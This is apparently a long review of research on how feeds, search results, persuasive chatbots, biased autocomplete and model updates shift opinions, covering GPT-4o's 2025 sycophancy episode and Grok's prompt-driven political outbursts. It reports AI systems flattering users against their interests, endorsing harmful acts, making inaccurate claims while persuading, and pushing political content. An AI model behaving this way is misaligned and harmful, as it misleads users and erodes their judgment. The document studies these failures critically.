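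The test of turning ranking off had three times as many people as the test of turning it on and was more precise, so sample size doesn't explain the difference between the two columns. Turning ranking off changed the combined index by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, and the published P value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If turning ranking off had undone the effect of turning it on, the estimate would have been near −0.12.

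Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The ranked feed introduces users to conservative activists, some users follow them, and a chronological feed then keeps showing those activists' posts. The researchers found that if users newly switched to the ranked feed had gone back to the chronological one, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had stayed on it. This would also explain the Facebook results, since people who had spent years on a ranked feed had already chosen whom to follow.

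That explanation is plausible, but no participant turned ranking on and then off again, so the two columns describe different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on traits like these, but people who change a default setting may also respond differently to what they read. The final survey came at the end of the seven weeks, so the experiment doesn't show how long the new opinions lasted.

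In the raw figures, 41% of users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one did not view Zelensky positively after seven weeks. The share was the same among people who had used the ranked feed all along, and 33% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. The pattern is similar for policy priorities and the Trump investigations. If ranking caused these differences, its effect seems to level off within weeks instead of growing year after year.

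It is also unclear which part of the ranking changed people's minds. Conservative posts rose only from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed, while posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Reading fewer news reports about the war in Ukraine may change someone's view of it even if no activist persuades them. Most of the change seems to have been among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The ranking therefore seems to have strengthened opinions people already leaned towards more than it converted opponents.

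Policy priorities are the closest these experiments came to measuring values, because they show which problems people care about most. But a person may also rank immigration higher because it has been in their feed all week, and lower again once the feed changes. Party loyalty, which didn't change, is probably more deeply held. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

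All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals while their friends kept the usual feed. If ranking rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, which changes what everyone sees, even people with a chronological feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for every user at once. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user, although they rose in a third of the runs, and users spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already followed. The simulation covers attention but not opinions, so it can't show whether changing everyone's feed would move opinions further than changing the feeds of a few thousand people.

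## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots and writing assistants

Feeds and search engines influence people by selecting from what others have written. A chatbot writes its own text and can answer a reader's objections one by one, so findings from experiments on feeds and rankings may not apply to it. Since 2022, researchers have tested AI answers, conversations and writing suggestions directly. They have found that a few minutes of conversation can move people's stated opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, but most of this change disappears within months. Nearly all of these experiments used paid participants, so it is hard to know how ordinary users would respond.

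### From a list of links to one answer

Before chatbots became popular, voice assistants and the boxes above Google's results had begun giving one answer instead of a list of links. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this format in three experiments with a total of 1,736 American voters.

The first two experiments again used Epstein's mock search engine and the 2010 Australian election. For some people, a box above the search results began with a sentence such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." The box had little additional effect when the results favoured the same candidate. VMP, the percentage increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

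In the second experiment, the search results alternated between the candidates, so only the box was biased. VMP among the 119 people who saw a box was 38.6%. The paper gives separate percentages for people who did and didn't notice the bias, and these are possible only if 44 of the 119 chose the favoured candidate beforehand and 61 did afterwards. That is a net shift of 14% of the group, but it brought the favoured candidate's share to only about half. Each candidate was favoured in roughly half of the boxes, so the share would also have been near half if the boxes had no effect. Much of the rise may therefore reflect an unusually low starting point. However, people also moved from neutral to slightly preferring the box's candidate on a separate 11-point scale, so the box probably had some effect.

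In the third experiment, 1,138 participants chose questions from a list and a simulated voice assistant answered aloud, with no search results shown. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 43.8% after one biased answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. Among all participants who heard biased answers, the net shift was about a fifth after one answer and a third after six.

One answer had such a large effect because participants knew almost nothing else about the candidates. The candidates came from Australia's 2019 election, and participants rated their familiarity with each at little more than 1 out of 10. In one scripted answer, the favoured candidate wanted closer ties with the United States, while his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Other participants heard the same answer with the names swapped. The researchers also avoided abortion and similar subjects because Americans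 might already have had firm views on them.

Only 4.9% of people who heard one biased answer reported any bias, compared with 40.7% of those who heard six. In Epstein's earlier search experiments, people who noticed bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. In the experiments with answers, people who noticed bias moved less than those who didn't in the second experiment and after four answers, but there was no clear difference after six.

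Epstein and colleagues calculate that biased answers could shift 2.9 million votes in an American election with 150 million voters, if a tenth of those voters were undecided and relied on such answers. Their calculation assumes that all 15 million undecided voters ask about the candidates and that every answer favours the same side.

### Conversations about political issues

A language model can argue with users as well as give scripted answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults for the largest test of this so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on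 average.

On average, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side on the agreement scale than people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, moving people 2.9 points further. The message alone therefore moved people by about 7 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive and personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A smaller study can easily miss a difference of 3 points, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

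Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

- Telling the model to provide facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.
- For the open models, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most. Sending that reply added 2.3 points.
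- Using ten times as much computing power to train the model added about 1.6 points.
- Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points.

The most persuasive methods also led models to make more factual claims, and often made those claims less accurate. An automated checker, which the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

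False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Models probably make false claims because they run out of good facts when pushed to produce many. These claims still harm listeners, who end up with more false beliefs even if those beliefs weren't what changed their minds.

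### Candidates in real elections

People had probably thought less about most of the 707 issues than about a presidential election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the American conversations lasted about six minutes and moved people's preference between the candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100.

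The researchers also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot.

| Candidate | Gain in people intending to vote for the candidate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris, United States | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
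| Donald Trump, United States | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

These gains would be smaller if measured against people who had no conversation, because the rival's chatbot shifted the other group toward the rival. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The smaller American effects fit the pattern in Epstein's experiments, where people changed their preferences less if they already knew the candidates, though the three countries differed in many other ways.

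Here too, the chatbot was more persuasive when it could use facts. Talking to Poilievre's chatbot increased the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 points, but only by 2.5 when the researchers told it not to use facts and evidence. In the United States, the chatbots also made a candidate's existing supporters about 2 points more likely to say they would vote, compared with supporters who had heard the other side. Both results measure stated intentions rather than actual voting.

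According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the effects were much larger than those usually found for political advertising, and roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. That share is close to Hackenburg and colleagues' figure for political issues. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this could have put them on their guard or encouraged them to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

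### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policies, typically for 14 minutes.

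| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about 1 point, a change small enough to be due to chance.

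The AI's main advantage was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited it to a human's speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI therefore didn't need to use each sentence better than a champion debater would. These results may not apply to spoken conversation, where an AI can't deliver 300 words almost immediately.

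In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21p more than people who had talked about something else, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7p more. A donation is a real action, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than starting a monthly payment.

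The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations and usually after about ten. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which chance could explain. When the researchers gave people in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated.

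The AI's lasting effect is small, but participants' politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain it, because that should fade within ten months. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, as the interval shows, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

### Changing minds and prompting action

A chatbot can also get people to act without changing their opinions much. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to visit another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

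The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the chatbot to use information about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The two effects were almost uncorrelated in both experiments. The researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, since one experiment had only 15 versions and the other eight, but an experiment on opinions is a poor guide to actions.

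The chatbot mainly changed the opinions of people who hadn't supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. The increase in signatures therefore resembles the effect of Facebook's voting message, which probably led people to act on preferences they already held.

### Suggestions that favour one side

In all the conversation experiments, people could see that someone was arguing with them. An AI writing assistant can influence people less openly, by suggesting how to finish their sentences. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. This group was twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph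 agreeing with that answer, and more likely to say afterwards that they believed it.

The second result matters more because a person in a hurry might accept a suggested sentence without believing it, so the paragraph alone is weak evidence of the writer's opinion. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on opinions in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardized tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes.

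In a survey after the writing task, people's answers again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, including among people who had not accepted the suggested text. That is equivalent to about 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. If the news summary is accurate, the suggestions had about as much immediate effect as a conversation with a persuasive chatbot.

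Digital Watch reports in *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* that most participants didn't notice the bias, and that warnings didn't prevent the shift, whether people saw them before or after writing. In Epstein's search experiments, by contrast, a warning banner and labels on the results weakened the effect, possibly because the labels showed people where to find pages supporting the other side. A warning about a writing assistant may make people suspicious without supplying the arguments the assistant left out.

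The suggestions also changed opinions more than reading similar arguments beforehand did. The researchers attribute this to people partly writing the biased text themselves, as psychologists have found that writing in favour of a view can lead people to adopt it. People may also have answered the survey to be consistent with what they had just written, in which case the change might not have lasted.

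In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people in divisive political conversations an assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. It improved the conversations but did not change people's positions on policy. This assistant and the one-sided assistant differed in purpose and in the tasks people used them for, but the comparison suggests that one-sided content influences opinions more than the presence of an AI helper does.

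### People who would never start the conversation

The strongest objection to applying these results to the public is that the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbots. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may never ask about immigration, and could close the window if the chatbot raised the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in all three of their papers. In 2025 they wrote that the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade people most may be the hardest to produce outside a survey.

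However, participants in the 2025 experiments continued for seven exchanges on average, though they could have stopped after two and still been paid. People seem to find these conversations interesting once they have begun, but this doesn't show how many would begin one without being paid. The Zurich team's experiment on Reddit didn't involve paying participants, but it took place in a forum that people visit to have their views challenged.

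Suppose 100 million voters use the same chatbot and its owner makes it favour one candidate. Lin and colleagues' result for Harris suggests that a conversation with the chatbot would raise the share of them who intend to vote for that candidate by about 2 points.

1. If every user had the conversation, the candidate would gain 100,000,000 × 0.02, or 2 million votes.
2. If only 5% of users had it, the gain would be 100,000 votes.
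3. If a third of the effect lasted until election day, about 33,000 votes would remain.

The 5% is invented, and the total depends heavily on it. The total would be under 7,000 with 1% and about 133,000 with 20%. The statistical uncertainty in the measured effect matters less, since its 95% interval gives a range of about 20,000 to 51,000 around the estimate of 33,000.

Averaged over all users, the effect immediately after the conversations would be 0.1 points, about a quarter of the estimated effect of Facebook's 2010 voting message on turnout. The conversation has a much larger effect on each person who has it, but Facebook's message needed no cooperation from users.

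The figure in the example could be too high or too low. People who ask a chatbot about an election may be committed voters who are hard to persuade, or undecided ones who want advice and will follow it. They may also return several times, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that future research should test whether repeated conversations maintain or increase the effect. Campaigns can also contact voters first, and some reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with them.

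Writing assistants partly avoid the problem of voluntary exposure. Users don't have to seek political advice. They only have to write about a political subject with suggestions turned on. The effect would still be limited to people who do so, because a biased assistant has little opportunity to promote a view on the death penalty to someone writing an email about a delivery.

### How close the measured opinions come to values

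The September 2026 follow-up comes closest to testing value shaping, because it had a control group and repeated its questions months later. The remaining 1.9 points are evidence that a single conversation can have a lasting effect on what people approve of.

However, these people may have changed their beliefs about what the policies would do, not their values. Much of the persuasion seems to have worked this way, since the most effective conversations contained the most factual claims. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers also tried moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's existing moral values), but it worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

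The writing experiments used topics closer to moral values, such as the death penalty. But a person may oppose the death penalty because she thinks killing is wrong or because she thinks executions don't deter murder, and a single rating of support can't distinguish these reasons. The survey also came directly after the writing task, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The donation experiment measured a morally significant action, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up.

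## When one model update changes an assistant for everyone

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told a model which side to argue for. A company can also change how its assistant treats people without promoting a cause, by updating the model that all its users share. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. A few weeks later, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began raising a political claim in replies to unrelated questions. These episodes show how quickly a company can change what an assistant writes. Evidence on how flattery affects people comes from separate experiments.

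### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the company's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

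OpenAI traces the problem to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much to weight each one. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

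The weights can change which answer training favours. Suppose a user describes shouting at her sister and asks whether she was right. In this invented example, a flattering answer scores 9 out of 10 for user approval and 4 for everything else, while a frank answer scores 6 and 8. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 5.0. If it counts for 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.6, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

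OpenAI's early assessment is that something like this happened, because the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so generally. Only OpenAI could test which change had caused the flattery that outsiders could see.

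### Why the tests approved it

OpenAI ran automated tests before the release, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

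The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it measured nearly the same thing that the training rewarded. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, then judged it by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on all of these. A larger test would only have shown more precisely that people liked the model. To find the problem, OpenAI needed to measure something else, such as whether the advice was good.

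OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So nobody had the flattering version for more than about five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode.

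OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

These changes address the failure OpenAI described, but the company still decides whether a model passes. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is better than counting clicks on a single answer, though a user could be satisfied for years with an assistant that always takes her side. The flattery in April was crude enough that users noticed and complained within days, but a milder version might have lasted much longer.

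### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

A company can change a system prompt without retraining the model, and the change can affect every conversation at once. OpenAI changed its prompt to reduce the flattery, and similar changes caused the problems at xAI.

On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok about a player's statistics, and the chatbot's reply brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok gave other users similar replies for several hours. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt early that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's claim that the change had circumvented its review process.

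Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because it can produce a plausible explanation without information about the cause. xAI confirmed that an instruction existed, but outsiders couldn't check whether the company had approved it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). This time the company published its system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

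In July, xAI changed Grok's instructions again, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed one of Grok's directives on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

The company and its owner gave three explanations:

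- On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", so people could manipulate it.
- xAI later said that a code update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that this update was live for 16 hours.
- On 12 July, Musk said he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model, as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

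All three could be partly true. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models learn from unfiltered online text and that the changes seemed to have made Grok more likely to reproduce the toxic part of it. But he was judging from outside, and Grok's public posts can't show how much each cause contributed.

The *New York Times* tested the effect of the instructions more directly by giving Grok the system prompts xAI had used at different times and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination,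 according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

This is good evidence that a company can shift a chatbot's politics by editing its instructions, but may not get the shift it wants. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations on X, where people rarely ask survey questions. The test also measured only Grok's answers, not whether they changed readers' minds.

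### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They reported two of their three experiments on people in an October 2025 preprint, and *Science* published all three in March 2026.

The researchers first gave 11 models personal questions and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done. One user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. In the most popular reply on Reddit, a person explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o instead called the user's intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder.

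The main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict.

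These rates also leave out answers that took no clear position. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. On a third set of 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, models gave an explicit verdict on about 1,432 and endorsed the act in 47% of those, or roughly one in ten of all the statements. Cheng and colleagues reply that a neutral answer can also sound like approval, and the preprint reports similar results when they counted implicit approval. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also older than the ones most people use now.

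In the first two experiments on people, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers had set it up either to take the user's side or not to. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

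| Experiment | Effect on feeling in the right (95% interval) | Effect on willingness to repair (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

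Each effect is the difference between people who got flattering replies and people who got critical ones. Converted to a 100-point scale, the effects in the live conversation were about 17 points for feeling in the right and 8 for willingness to repair. Chatbots arguing about British politics moved people by 9.4 points on average, but that figure is relative to people who had no persuasive conversation.

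There was no such group here. If half of the gap came from criticism making people less sure they were right, flattery made them surer by only about 0.5 points in the live conversation. The researchers considered a neutral reply as a baseline, but people often took neutral replies as approval too. The third experiment also had no independent verdict on who was to blame. Some participants may have been in the right, so we can't assume that becoming more certain made them more mistaken.

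Neither changing the tone of the reply nor telling people it came from an AI made a detectable difference to either outcome. The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain some of the effect. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. After critical advice, 75% of the messages apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattering advice. This analysis was exploratory, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than choosing a number on a scale.

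People nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more, and in the live conversation they were 13% more willing to return to it. Some called it "objective" or "honest". If a company had run the live experiment as an A/B test and recorded only ratings and willingness to return, it would have chosen the flattering model without knowing that it made people less willing to make up after a quarrel.

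### Closer to values than a vote

Willingness to apologize is closer to a value than voting intention is, since a voter can switch candidates without changing what she cares about. Someone deciding whether to apologize is judging her own conduct and what she owes another person. A lasting decline in people's willingness to admit fault would therefore count as value shaping.

Even so, the experiments don't show that anyone's values changed. A man may still believe that people should apologize when they are wrong, and the chatbot may simply have convinced him that he wasn't wrong this time. Researchers could test for a broader change by asking him about other disputes that he had never discussed with the chatbot. If he had become less willing to apologize in those too, the flattery would have affected more than his belief about one quarrel. Cheng and colleagues measured people right after a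 single session, so their results can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months of similar advice.

Reaching people is less of a problem here than in the experiments on political persuasion, because people already ask chatbots about their personal lives. According to surveys cited by Cheng and colleagues, nearly a third of American teenagers talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked one for relationship advice.

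### A billion users and many different answers

ChatGPT's audience has more than doubled since the April 2025 update. It had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*) and 1.2 billion by late September (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*), about 20 times the number of people who saw Facebook's voting message in 2010. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) also gives the 1.2 billion figure and reports that more than 100 million people pay for the service.

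These are OpenAI's own counts, and they include anyone who used ChatGPT during the week, even if only to get one recipe. They give an upper limit on how many people an update could reach in a week, but they don't measure how many ask for advice about a quarrel.

Users of the same model don't all read the same text, because its answers depend on the question, the user's instructions, any stored information about the user, and some randomness. In July 2025, several people found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before choosing a side in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk’s views* describes one such case, in which Grok answered "Israel". Another user reported that it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

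The same tendency in a model can push users in different directions. Suppose a husband and wife separately ask a sycophantic chatbot about an argument they have had, and it tells each of them that they were right. Each moves further towards their own side, so their average view of who was right doesn't change, but both are now less likely to apologize. Similarly, a chatbot that agreed with every voter might not help either party, even if it made both sides more certain. An instruction to favour one political position, by contrast, pushes most users the same way and could change the overall vote.

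People who use the same model are also exposed to the same faults. One person's friends might include a flatterer and a blunt critic, whose errors partly cancel out, but if ChatGPT becomes more flattering, it does so for all its users in the same week. Switching to a competitor may not help much, since all 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions more often than humans did.

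In its first account, OpenAI concedes that a single default can't suit everyone and promises a choice of personalities. Offering a choice would make the assistant less uniform but might not make it less sycophantic, because many users would probably choose the version that agrees with them.

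## Does the multiplication argument carry over to AI and to values?

The experiments on messages, feeds, rankings and chatbots measured different outcomes, after periods ranging from a few minutes to ten months. The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Outcome | Effect | Compared with | Measured after | Independent repeat | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook voting message, 2010 | Turnout in public records | +0.39 points | No message | Same day | None known | No |
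| Facebook hiding positive posts, 2012 | Positive words in users' posts | −0.1 points | Posts hidden at random | Same week | None known | No |
| Biased search results, United States | Stated vote | +16 to +21 points | Neutral order | Minutes | None known | Yes |
| Chronological Facebook feed, 2020 | Affective polarization | Under 0.03 standard deviations | Ranked feed | About six weeks | None known | Yes |
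| Turning on X's ranked feed, 2023 | Views on policy and current events | +0.12 standard deviations | Chronological feed | Seven weeks | None known | Yes |
| Chatbot arguing for a policy | Agreement, from 0 to 100 | +12.9 points, later +1.9 | No persuasion | Minutes, then five to ten months | Immediate effect only | Yes |
| Flattering chatbot | Willingness to repair a quarrel, from 1 to 7 | −0.49 | Critical chatbot | Minutes | None known | Yes |

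To get from effects like these to the claim that AI could shape the values of hundreds of millions of people, one has to accept six premises:

1. The effect is real, not the product of chance or a flaw in the experiment.
2. It holds across the whole population in the sum.
3. It lasts.
4. It pushes people the same way.
5. Rivals and other influences don't cancel it.
6. The outcome is a value, or leads to a change in values.

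If the effect isn't real, the total is zero. Each of the next four premises can be partly true, which shrinks the total. Suppose the multiplication predicts that an influence will move 2 million of 100 million people. If only half the population responds, half the effect fades, half of what remains cancels out because it pushes people in opposite directions, and rivals cancel half of the rest, the total falls to 125,000. The last premise affects what the total measures rather than its size.

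The evidence is strongest for the first premise. Two experiments suggest that a voting message raises turnout by a few tenths of a percentage point, and several teams have found that chatbots change stated opinions. The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Nearly all the chatbot experiments used paid volunteers, and on X, people new to the ranked feed changed their views while established users who stopped using the feed did not. People who have used an assistant for years may also respond to it less than newcomers do.

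### The argument over small effects

In *When small effects are impressive* (1992), Prentice and Miller argued that a small effect is worth taking seriously if a very slight intervention produced it or if it changed something that is hard to change. Facebook's voting message meets both conditions, because one box on a web page got people to vote. The emotion experiment has a weaker claim, since Facebook hid up to 90% of the positive posts in some users' feeds and changed one word in a thousand of what they wrote. But Prentice and Miller were explaining how a small effect can reveal an important psychological process, and an effect can do that without adding up to much.

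Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that an effect they call "very small" for explaining a single event can matter when it applies to many people. In their example, a political consultant is choosing between two television adverts for an audience of 30 million, and experiments have found a difference in effectiveness equal to a correlation (r) of 0.05. If about half of the viewers would do what the adverts ask, that correlation is a gap of 5 percentage points between the adverts, or 1.5 million people.

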